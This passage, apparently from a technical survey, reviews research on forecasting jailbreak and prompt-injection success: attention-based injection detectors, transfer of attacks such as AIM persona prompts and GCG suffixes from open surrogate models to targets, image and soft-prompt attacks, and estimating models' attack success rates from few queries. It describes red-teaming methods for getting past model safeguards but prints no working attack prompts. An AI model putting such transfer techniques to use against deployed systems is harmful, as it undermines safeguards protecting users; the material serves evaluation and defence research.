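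Attention Tracker (Hung, Ko et al., 2025) detects prompt injections from attention instead. Some attention heads, the units in a layer that each direct attention separately, shift their attention from the user's instruction to an injected one. The method finds these heads and measures how much attention the last token gives to the user's instruction in them. A low value suggests that the input contains an injection.

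Both methods are detectors. Their developers tested how well they separate inputs that contain an injected instruction from inputs that don't, not how well they predict whether the model will obey it. A perfect detector would have flagged every page in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues without indicating which few injections would work.

The underlying scores might still predict success. The link is more direct for Attention Tracker, because an injected instruction that takes attention away from the user's task seems more likely to replace that task. To test this, researchers would have to use only inputs that contain injections, label whether the model carried out each one, and calculate the AUROC within each type of injection. They could also train a probe on TaskTracker's activation differences to predict whether the model obeys an injected instruction, instead of whether one is present.

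## Forecasting whether an attack transfers to another model

A tester who cannot read the target's activations can still run an attack on an open surrogate model and use the result as a forecast. An attack transfers if it works on both models. In a talk, Angell (2026) gave two reasons for starting with a surrogate: testers can use fewer attack methods on a closed model, and its provider may ban them for attacking it.

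Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues cite Demontis and colleagues (2019) for the view that transfer depends partly on how complex the models are and how similar their gradients are. A gradient lists how much a slight increase in each pixel would raise a classifier's error. Let **g** be the surrogate's gradient and **h** the target's. A small change **d** to the image raises the target's error by about **h** · **d**. An attacker who can see only the surrogate chooses **d** in the direction of **g**. The target's error then rises by a fraction cos(**g**, **h**) of the largest rise that a change of that size could cause, so a cosine of 0.3 gives 30% of the possible effect. This calculation also requires access to the target's internals, and it assumes tiny changes, which are possible for pixels but not for words.

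### Strength on the surrogate, success on the target

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) measured how well results on one language model forecast results on another. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 attack strategies to make 10,329 prompts. They then sampled ten responses to every prompt from each of 20 open models, about two million responses in total. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between half a billion and 70 billion parameters.

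A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1. The researchers chose a strict judge because judges that count non-refusals as successes make attacks seem to transfer more than they do.

An attack prompt's strength is its mean score over the surrogate's ten responses, and its success is its highest score over the target's ten responses. For example, a prompt that scores 0.8 in six of the surrogate's responses and 0 in the other four has a strength of 0.48. If the same prompt scores 0.75 in one of the target's responses and 0 in the other nine, its success is 0.75. The researchers then computed the AUROC of strength against success, which is the chance that a prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the surrogate than one that failed.

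Taking the highest of ten scores suits an attacker who needs only one success, but it makes the target look more vulnerable than a single attempt would. It can still miss rare successes, and Angell said ten samples were nowhere near enough to find them, although most jailbreak researchers take fewer. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from the lowest possible value to the highest, so a single response would be a particularly poor measure of strength.

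### Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap

An attack's strength on the surrogate model predicted its success on the target model well for some pairs of models and poorly for others. To explain the difference, Angell, Brinkmann and He measured how similarly two models represent the same harmless prompts.

They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and saved the activations at the last token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the most similar activations and recorded a link to each. Every model therefore has a graph of 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 links. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap of two models is

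overlap = links in both graphs / links in at least one graph

Suppose each prompt has only three neighbours. For a question about baking bread, one model's nearest prompts are about pizza dough, cake and yeast, and the other's are about cake, yeast and beer. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the overlap for this prompt is 0.5.

The overlap is lower than the share of links that the models have in common. If a share *s* of each model's million links also appears in the other graph, the two graphs together contain 2 − *s* million different links, so

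overlap = *s* / (2 − *s*), and therefore *s* = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap).

An overlap of 0.28 means the models share about 44% of their links, and 0.42 means about 59%. Two models that chose neighbours at random would share 1%, an overlap of about 0.005. The overlap between any two models rarely exceeded 0.5.

The measure compares only which prompts are neighbours, so it works even when the models' activation vectors differ in length or the models tokenize text differently. It also needs no harmful prompts or generated answers.

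### What the overlap forecasts

Pairs of models with high overlap never showed weak transfer. Among pairs with low overlap, transfer varied and was sometimes strong. A tester whose surrogate resembles the target therefore has some reason to trust the surrogate's ranking of attacks, but low similarity doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. Angell described the correlation as loose.

The 190 pairs formed by the 20 models are not independent observations, because each model belongs to 19 of them. One unusual model can therefore shift a tenth of the points. Only 57 of the pairs are within a family, and these tend to have higher overlap, probably because developers train related models on similar data or train one on another's outputs. Knowing that two models are both Llamas would give a tester some of the same information without any measurement.

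Angell reported a stronger correlation among models with at least 14 billion parameters and suggested that similarity matters more for larger models. Only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, four of which are between models in the same family, so a few related pairs could account for much of the stronger correlation.

A high AUROC also means only that the surrogate ranks the attacks well. Most of them may still fail on the target, and Angell says the success rates in this experiment were fairly low.

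Differences between attack strategies can also raise the AUROC, just as they made perplexity look predictive. Angell, Brinkmann and He found that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. They think persona attacks exploit something models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of individual models. A simpler explanation for the ciphers may be that many of the smaller models could not decode them. Either way, if personas tend to work on both models of a pair and ciphers on neither, the surrogate will rank the prompts well overall even if it cannot identify which persona prompts will transfer. Computing the AUROC within each strategy would test for this effect.

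Persona attacks can also be strong on one model and weak on another. AIM, which asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B. Angell recalls that it worked very well on three to six of the 20 models and was not very strong on the rest. A tester who used Qwen2.5 7B as the surrogate would have overestimated AIM's strength on most of the other models.

An audience member at Angell's talk raised a more basic objection. A model would arrange harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, but would refuse harmful requests only afterwards. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample, but replied that a correlation is more impressive when it appears even on harmless prompts. That is a fair defence of the finding, but not of the measure as a general predictor. All 20 models had received safety training, so the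 experiment did not compare models with and without it. A tester who compares an ordinary open model with a version whose refusals have been removed should expect a high overlap and very different results.

If the target is closed, nobody outside the company can compute the overlap. Testers can instead use what they know about the target's origins, or compare the two models' responses, which requires no internal access.

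### Making two models more alike

A correlation between similarity and transfer could arise because both depend on something else, such as shared training data. Angell, Brinkmann and He therefore increased the similarity in three pairs of models from different families by training the smaller model on the larger one's answers to harmless requests. The overlap rose in all three pairs, with the largest gain, from 0.28 to 0.42, between Qwen2.5 14B and the largest Gemma 2 model. In every pair, attacks that were strong on the smaller model then succeeded more often on the larger one.

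The researchers measured this gain by setting a threshold, selecting every attack whose strength on the smaller model reached it, and averaging the success of those attacks on the larger model. The larger model and the prompts stayed the same, so the average could rise only because the training changed which attacks reached the threshold. For example, suppose 100 attacks reach it before training and 20 of them work on the larger model, a rate of 20%. After training, 40 reach it and 16 work, a rate of 40%. The rate doubles even though no attack has become more effective, because the smaller model is now better at selecting attacks that work on the larger one.

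Better selection is the benefit a forecaster wants, but it is weaker evidence about why jailbreaks transfer. The researchers also optimised new attacks on the smaller models, and those made after the training transferred more often than those made before. They again kept only attacks above a strength threshold, so selection may account for part of this gain.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate similarity, because the training also changed what the smaller models refuse. After Qwen2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B, it began refusing AIM prompts, as Llama did, though it had previously answered them. The overlap rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer changed somewhat differently. The researchers attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity at one layer, whereas an attack's success depends on the whole model. The experiment covered only three pairs, with one training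 run for each, so it suggests only that training a surrogate to resemble its target tends to make it a better guide to which attacks will work on the target.

### Transfer in one direction only

The overlap between two models is the same whichever of them is the target, but transfer can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that GCG suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 1B, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than suffixes optimised on Qwen worked on Llama. Angell, Brinkmann and He compared pairs of models using a symmetric measure of transfer, which hides such differences.

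Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also tested whether their three activation measures explain transfer between these two models. The measures are refusal connectivity (how far a plain request points in the refusal direction), suffix push (how far the suffix moves it back along that direction) and orthogonal shift (how far the suffix moves it in other directions). As before, they fitted a logistic regression that adjusted for individual questions and suffixes. The first column below shows the same analysis within Qwen for comparison.

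| | Within Qwen | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix-question pairs | 990,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Refusal connectivity, coefficient | −1.29 | −1.26 | −1.64 (not significant) |
| Suffix push, coefficient | 3.05 | 1.34 | −0.99 (not significant) |
| Orthogonal shift, coefficient | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.59 (not significant) |
| Variance explained by the measures | 68.8% | 35.4% | 4.0% |
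| Same, plus question and suffix effects | 83.7% | 66.6% | 98.3% |

For transfer from Llama to Qwen, the coefficients have the same signs as within Qwen, and the measures explain about a third of the variance. An increase of one standard deviation in suffix push multiplies the odds of success by only about 4, compared with about 21 within Qwen.

For transfer from Qwen to Llama, none of the three measures has a significant effect. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues think so few of these attacks succeeded that the regression had almost no variation to explain. The coefficient for refusal connectivity supports this explanation. It is larger than in the other direction but still not significant, so its margin of error must be very wide. The 98.3% in the last row probably means that a few unusual questions or suffixes account for nearly all the successes. Nobody could have known this without running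 the attacks, so the figure doesn't indicate a good forecast.

The regression therefore failed for the kind of transfer red teams usually care about, from an easily broken open model to a more resistant target. This failure doesn't show that the measures are useless for such transfers, because a test with enough successes, perhaps using stronger attacks, could still find a relation.

### Targets built from a known model

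Many companies build their models by fine-tuning an open one, which means training it further on their own data. An outsider may then know which open model the target was built from without having access to the target. *One Leak Away* (2025) examines whether the open model's activations can be used to predict which jailbreaks will transfer to models fine-tuned from it.

The researchers trained probes on the original model's activations to predict whether an attack would transfer to a fine-tuned version. They used labels from several fine-tuned versions and tested the probes on one they had left out. For models descended from Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose with layer depth and settled at around 75% or higher from about the 15th layer onwards. The probes make a forecast for each prompt, which is more specific than a similarity score for a pair of models, and a tester can compute it without access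 to the target model.

An accuracy of 75% is hard to interpret without the base rate. If 70% of the jailbreaks failed to transfer, a predictor that always forecast failure would score 70%. The left-out version also came from the same family as the versions used for training, so the result doesn't show whether the predictor works on targets from other families.

### Images that work on one model only

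An attacker can also optimise the pixels of an image, rather than text, until the image makes a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Unlike a typographic injection, such an image usually contains no readable words. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models to test whether these images transfer.

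Every optimised image worked on the model it was made for, but almost none worked on any other model, even when the two models shared a vision network or a language model. Whether the language model had received safety training made no difference either. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on models outside the group.

The researchers then tried targets increasingly similar to the attacked model. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the responses were.

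| Target | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | – | about 87.5% |
| Same starting point, extra training data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Same starting point, training divided into two stages | – | no transfer |

A shared component or a shared starting point thus did not reliably predict transfer. In a final experiment, images optimised against eight models closely related to a target transferred almost perfectly to it, except when the target was the model with two-stage training. Schaeffer and colleagues call these models "highly similar" to the target but acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of the term, so their finding is more useful for explaining why transfer failed than for predicting when it will succeed.

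### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the failures by separating attacks on a model's input from attacks on its activations. For example, one network might turn an input into a list of activations **a** and output **w** · **a**, where **w** is a list of weights. A second network that applies the same rotation to both **a** and **w** computes the same output for every input. Any input that fools the first network therefore also fools the second, but a change added directly to the activations can affect the two outputs differently.

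For example, if the first network has weights (1, 0) and activations (2, 1), its output is 2. Rotating both lists by 90 degrees gives the second network weights (0, −1) and activations (1, −2), and its output is also 2. Adding (3, 0) to each network's activations raises the first network's output to 5 but leaves the second's at 2.

With thousands of activations, a random rotation nearly always ruins the attack. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, equals the cosine of a random angle. With *H* activations, the average absolute value of this cosine is about √(2/(π*H*)). When *H* is 4,096, the effect on the second network is about 1.2% as large on average, and half the time it is in the opposite direction.

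All language models read text, but an image reaches the language model through a projector, a small network that converts the vision network's output into activations the language model can use. Developers train a separate projector for each model. Gupta and colleagues argue that the same pixels therefore produce unrelated changes in different models, so an optimised image behaves like an attack on activations. The conference version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), gives this lack of geometric alignment as the deciding mechanism and reports that aligning the models' activations restores transfer.

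Several experiments support the explanation. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others from the same collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. Success ranged from 0% to 100% across targets, and seemed higher when the models shared a language model. Text attacks could therefore transfer between the kind of models that had resisted transferred images, but the wide range means a tester could assume little about any particular target. Attacks also transferred when the researchers bypassed the projector and optimised the activations that enter the language model.

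They also tested soft prompts on text-only language models. A soft prompt is a list of optimised numbers that the attacker inserts in place of word embeddings, which requires access to the model's internals. The researchers compared 13 versions of one small Llama model from different points in fine-tuning, and separately compared models from different developers.

| Models compared | Average cosine | CKA | Did soft prompts transfer? |
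|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | Consistently |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost never |

The average cosine compares the two models' activations for the same text, number by number. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among many texts in one model with the pattern in the other. Only the cosine separates the two groups cleanly. Some pairs of independently developed models had CKA scores as high as 0.99, even though soft prompts hardly ever transferred between such models.

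Rotation explains this difference. Rotating one model's activations changes their cosine with the other model's, but it doesn't change the similarities among texts within the model. CKA and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap depend only on those similarities, so rotation doesn't affect them. If two models differed only by a rotation, their overlap would be 1 and text attacks would transfer perfectly between them, but an attack on activations would probably fail. A high overlap is therefore no reason to expect an optimised image to transfer.

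The cosine looks more suitable for that purpose, but nobody has shown that it can grade pairs of models that are only moderately similar. Gupta and colleagues compared only near-identical models with nearly unrelated ones. Their soft prompts also varied a good deal in strength between runs, and they describe their similarity measures as heuristic. The cosine also requires both models to have activation lists of the same length, which rules out many combinations of surrogate and target even when a tester can inspect the internals of both.

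## Estimating a model's overall vulnerability from a few responses

Testers can also compare a new model's responses with those of models that have already been tested. If it responds much like some of them, their results may indicate how often attacks on it will succeed. Companies need a new estimate whenever they update a model or change its system prompt, the standing instructions they add to it, because either change can make attacks more or less successful.

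Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, use this idea to predict a target model's attack success rate over a fixed set of prompts. Their method queries the target only a few times. Because it predicts an overall rate, a red team cannot use it to determine whether a particular attack will work.

### From responses to a map

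Every model answers the same *m* questions, and an encoder turns each response into an embedding. If a model answers a question several times, the researchers average those embeddings. The distance between models *i* and *k* is

*D*(*i*, *k*) = √[ (1/*m*) × Σ ‖**x**ᵢⱼ − **x**ₖⱼ‖² ]

where **x**ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s average embedding for question *j* and the sum runs over all *m* questions.

Suppose there are two questions, and the encoder turns a flat refusal into (1, 0) and a full answer into (0, 1). Model A refuses both questions and has a known attack success rate of 10%. Model B answers both and has a rate of 70%. A new model, C, refuses the first question and answers the second with many warnings, which the encoder turns into (0.6, 0.8). A and C match on the first question and have a squared distance of 0.8 on the second, so the distance between them is √(0.8/2) = 0.63. The same calculation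 gives 1.10 for B and C. C is closer to A, so the nearest-neighbour forecast for C is A's rate, 10%. Direct sampling, which counts successes, would forecast 50% if the judge counted the answer with warnings as a success.

The next step is to place the models on a map so that the distances between them match the calculated ones as closely as possible. The technique, classical multidimensional scaling, squares the distances, centres them by subtracting row and column averages, and keeps the few directions in which the models differ most. Three models always fit exactly on a flat map. For larger collections, Helm, Liu and Yang usually kept eight dimensions.

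The method predicts a new model's attack success rate from the rates of tested models near it on the map. In one experiment, the researchers averaged the rates of the five nearest models. A judge must label the tested models' responses, but the new model's position depends only on the embeddings of its responses.

### The models and prompts

Helm, Liu and Yang collected responses from 82 models by 24 providers and used the 79 with complete data for prediction. The 2,622 prompts came from *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of jailbreaks that span several turns of conversation. The researchers sent only the final turn of each, which may have weakened attacks that rely on earlier turns.

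About a tenth of the prompts (254) are harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The researchers included them in each model's overall success rate, so the rate partly measures how willing the model is to answer harmless questions.

They judged whether attacks succeeded in two ways, by searching responses for refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4o-mini. The average success rate was 51% with the phrase search and 23% with GPT-4o-mini, but the models' rates under the two methods had a correlation of 0.86. The choice of judge therefore affects a forecast of the success rate more than a ranking of models. The results below use the phrase search unless stated otherwise.

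In each of 200 random splits, 50 models served as references and the other 29 as new models. The researchers forecast the new models' rates using 1 to 100 randomly chosen prompts.

### Where the map helps

These forecasts can help researchers decide which models to test fully or defend first. Helm, Liu and Yang therefore measured how well the forecasts identified the most vulnerable quarter of models. Precision is the share of flagged models that are in that quarter, and recall is the share of the quarter that is flagged. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.25.

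With five prompts, the map scored 0.67 and direct sampling 0.59. With 50 prompts, about 2% of the full set, the map scored 0.87 alone and 0.94 when combined with direct sampling. The 0.94, which the paper's abstract highlights, comes mostly from direct sampling. The combination is a weighted average of the two forecasts, with weights chosen on the reference models. Direct sampling received 17% of the weight at one prompt and 84% at 50 prompts.

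Direct sampling improves quickly because its random error shrinks as prompts are added. With *m* prompts and a true rate of *p*, the standard error is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). The middle column below applies this formula to a true rate of 50%, and the last column shows how much the map reduced the average error of direct sampling in the experiment.

| Prompts | Standard error of direct sampling | Error removed by adding the map |
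|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 percentage points | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10 | 16 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.3 |

With a single prompt, direct sampling can only forecast a success rate of 0% or 100%. The map can make a reasonable forecast from very little data because it uses the full text of the response and the known success rates of 50 other models. But models with similar responses can have different success rates, and more prompts don't remove the resulting error.

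The method also worked on 100 system prompts for one small model, Gemma 3 4B. Attacks succeeded between 22% and 80% of the time, depending on the system prompt. The combined forecast scored 0.62 with five test prompts, 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with 50. Testing all 100 configurations fully takes 262,200 responses, while testing each with ten prompts takes 1,000 in total. A company could use the ten-prompt test to decide which configurations to test fully first, but with a score of 0.73, it would miss some vulnerable ones if it never tested the rest. The method also needs fully tested configurations as references.

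### A simpler competitor

Item-response models, which psychologists developed for exams, can also estimate a success rate from a few prompts. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives each language model a vulnerability *v* and each prompt a difficulty *b*, where a higher *b* means that the attack works on fewer models:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v* − *b*)))

If two of five prompts succeed, direct sampling forecasts a 40% success rate regardless of which prompts were used. The Rasch model also accounts for how often those prompts work on other models, so its forecast is higher if they rarely work and lower if they usually do.

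With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model was more accurate than the map alone. The two use different information, and combining both with direct sampling gave the lowest error of any method that queried the target. With five prompts, the combined forecast was wrong by 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

A better item-response model might reduce the map's advantage. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) give each prompt a second number, *a*, which multiplies (*v* − *b*) in the formula and measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The information a prompt provides is then proportional to *a*² × P × (1 − P), which for a given *a* is highest when success and failure are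 equally likely. A tester can use this to choose each new prompt based on the model's earlier responses.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on up to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, which contain mostly plain requests rather than jailbreaks. On three benchmarks, about ten prompts chosen this way gave 18% to 34% lower error than ten random ones. With 50 prompts, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight. Careful selection therefore helps most when there are few prompts. The same is true of the map, but Helm, Liu and Yang chose their prompts at random and compared the map only with the Rasch model.

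The second number is also hard to estimate from few reference models. On one benchmark, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of their models to pick the 25 sharpest prompts. Those prompts kept only 28% of their apparent sharpness in the other half, and a statistical correction raised this to 68%. A tester with only 50 reference models would need such a correction.

### Choosing the reference models

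The random splits often put models from the same provider on both sides, so a new model could be closely related to some of the reference models. With five or more prompts, the map combined with direct sampling beat the average rate of the provider's other models under both judges, so family membership doesn't explain the whole result. But the first model from a new developer might be harder to forecast.

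Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, used a stricter test on ability benchmarks, leaving the new model's entire family out of the references. On mathematics problems, the map's average error with one question was 0.147, compared with 0.353 for direct sampling. With 64 questions, direct sampling was more accurate, with an error of 0.039 compared with the map's 0.070. At least for ability, the map's advantage with few questions therefore doesn't depend on having the new model's relatives among the references.

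The mathematical argument for the map assumes that models close together on it have similar scores and that the references include models close to the new one. An average of neighbours' rates also can't fall below the lowest rate among the references, so the forecast will be too high for a new model that resists attacks better than every reference model.

The original map also requires every model to have answered the same questions, which is a problem for a company with old, incomplete test records. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, remove this requirement by comparing responses to different questions and giving more weight to pairs of similar questions. On one set of 18 ability tasks, their version had an average error of 0.137 with one question per task, compared with 0.171 for the original map. They haven't tested whether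 it predicts attack success.

### Predicting from harmless questions

Helm, Liu and Yang also built a separate map from each category of prompt, using 70 prompts at a time, and used each map to predict success rates in the other categories. The map built from harmless questions predicted these rates about as well as the median map built from harmful ones. The researchers suggest that the map captures a model's general behaviour, and that testers may not need to send harmful requests to assess a model's safety.

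However, the harmless questions resembled harmful requests, and the models often refused them. On 100 of these questions, a subset of the models complied only 73% of the time. The map may therefore work partly because models that refuse harmless look-alikes also refuse harmful requests. Across 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that those that scored well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to score badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless look-alikes, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Questions about cooking or geography, which almost no model refuses, might be much less informative.

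Harmless answers also reflect a model's capability, which is related to its vulnerability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test were usually harder to jailbreak, although four early Llama models were more resistant than expected from their scores. Helm, Liu and Yang didn't compare their map with a forecast based on such scores. That forecast would require no new queries if a model's score were already public.

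### Changes that harmless questions miss

A map built from harmless questions, like the overlap of activations on harmless prompts, can miss a change that affects only refusals. This could happen with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and block or redirect those on certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one evaluation company saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Questions on other subjects would probably place Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very close together on the map, even though they handle some dangerous requests differently.

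A safety layer that rarely refuses harmless requests is especially hard to detect with ordinary questions. The classifier system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. A tester who sent 50 typical requests would have about a 97.5% chance of seeing no refusals.

Fine-tuning can cause the opposite error by removing refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. If the fine-tuned model's harmless answers stayed similar to the original's, the map would place the two models close together, and the forecast of the fine-tuned model's vulnerability would be far too low.

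Including harmful prompts on the most important subjects should expose many of these changes, because the new model's refusals or answers would then affect its position. The forecast would still apply only to prompts like those used to test the reference models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

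### Choosing a defence to copy

Helm, Liu and Yang also used the map to choose defences. Each defence was an example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 examples on 99 attacks and kept the one that most reduced the attacks' success. They then tested whether to give a new model the defence chosen for its nearest neighbour among the 23.

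On 30 models, copying from the nearest neighbour reduced the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for copying from a model by the same provider. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Both differences are statistically significant, but the 0.9-point difference is too small to matter much in practice.

A company may not need 23 optimised defences. The researchers used the map to pick three representative models, and the defences optimised for those three achieved at least 93% of the reduction in attack success from all 23, under both judges. They see this as evidence that the models fall into three behavioural groups, but the grouping is weak because 67 of the 82 models belong to one group and the groups are poorly separated. A simpler explanation is that a few defences work well on most models. On the 15 models that received every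 defence, the best single defence reduced attack success by 28.2 points, slightly more than the 27.6 from choosing with the map. The researchers could identify that defence only after testing, but a company could also run tests to look for a good general defence.

These defences also made models refuse more harmless requests. On the 100 harmless look-alikes, compliance fell from 73% to 41% when models used their own optimised defence. In a check on 11 models with new attacks, refusals of harmless requests rose about as much as attack success fell.

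## Testing a predictor before relying on it

A predictor nearly always performs best on the data its developers used to build it, so anyone who plans to use it on other attacks needs to know how much its performance will drop. Finding out takes five steps: fixing the unit of prediction and the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, holding out whole groups of data, comparing the predictor with trivial baselines, reporting several performance measures with their uncertainty, and retesting whenever the target model changes.

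### Fix the unit and the judge

Before computing any scores, the tester writes down the unit of prediction, the target model's version and settings, the number of responses per prompt, and the rule for counting a response as a success. The email-assistant competition mentioned earlier had an unusually explicit rule (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025). A submission succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, no defence detected it, the model called the right tool, and the resulting message had the right recipient and content. A predictor trained on an intermediate stage, such as whether the model called the tool, could look accurate without predicting whether the attack succeeds.

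The most common mismatch is between harm and success, because many available scores come from harm detectors. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether such a score predicts success. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, wrote each in a plain form and inside one of five jailbreak templates, and sent the harmful ones to Llama 3.1 8B. The score came from a classifier that takes the model's attention as input and was trained only to recognise harmful prompts.

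| | Plain requests | Requests in a template |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| AUROC, success against failure among harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The score ranked a successful templated attack below a failed one in nearly four out of five pairs. That makes sense if the model refuses requests it detects as harmful. When every request is harmful, a low score marks those whose harm the model detects least, so it answers them more often. Kwon's harm probe predicted refusal moderately well, which fits this explanation.

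A red team could reverse the score and get an AUROC of 0.78 on these templates, but the direction isn't dependable. The score's AUROC was 0.491 on Mistral 7B, which complied with most of the plain requests anyway, and about 0.48 for two other attack methods on Llama. The sign of a mismatch between harm and success is therefore a high AUROC for detection with an AUROC near or below 0.5 for success. Finding it requires running the target and labelling its responses.

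Relabelling the same responses with a second judge can show whether a result depends on the first. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, found the 27 successes. A Qwen3 model with a written scoring guide agreed with only 14 of them and found no others. The harm score's AUROC stayed at 0.220, so the reversal doesn't depend on which of these judges is right. Luo and colleagues also tried a third judge, but it labelled about 30% of outright refusals as non-refusals, and they left its labels out of their conclusions. Testing a judge on a few dozen plain refusals before using it would catch this error with little effort.

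### Hold out whole groups

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the data, train on 80% and test on the rest. With attack data, this puts variants of the same attack and the same request in both the training and test sets, so a predictor can score well by matching test examples to similar training examples. A stricter test removes a whole group from training, tests on that group, and repeats this for every group. How to group the data depends on what will be new when the predictor is in use.

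| Group left out | What the predictor may have learned instead | How it looks in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Attack family | Each family's average success rate | Accuracy near or below chance on the omitted family |
| Request | Which requests the target answers readily | Different attacks on one request get similar scores |
| Target model and its relatives | Habits of one developer's models | Forecasts for a new developer's model are all too high or all too low |
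| Data source | The format and topics of each collection | Near-perfect scores on shuffled data and erratic ones on new sources |

The first row describes how Kirch and colleagues' probes performed on attack methods left out of training. The clearest evidence on the last row comes from probes that detect harmful input. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the activations of seven open models, each time using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections. The researchers then tested them on three other collections.

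The paper puts the resulting drop in accuracy at 15 to 99 percentage points, but the size of the drop depended on the type of prompt. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on two harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes mostly classified unfamiliar prompts as harmless. A badly placed cut-off can't fully explain this, because one probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench requests. That probe must have scored some harmless prompts as more harmful than every HarmBench request.

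### What the detection probes had learned

Wang and colleagues argue that the probes had learned the wording of the training prompts. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, with most accuracies above 95%. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless questions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process.

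The bread test is harsh because the probes had learned from almost identical sentences labelled as harmful, but it shows that sentence structure was enough to trigger them. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, though, three of the models were right at least 96% of the time on the original collections. So a probe can miss information that the model can use.

Training on more varied data helps, but doesn't remove the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 collections with 105,000 prompts in total, covering jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary text. It compared testing on a random split of the shuffled data with testing on each collection in turn after leaving it out of training.

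| Model | AUROC, shuffled data | AUROC, collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Six of the collections contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can label these prompts correctly just by recognising the collection. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from Llama's activations 89% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that this explains the whole gap, because removing 14 features that seemed tied to particular collections changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Seven standard methods for improving classifiers' performance on new sources didn't close the gap either. Some of the fall may also come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, which can each rank their own prompts well while using different parts of the scale.

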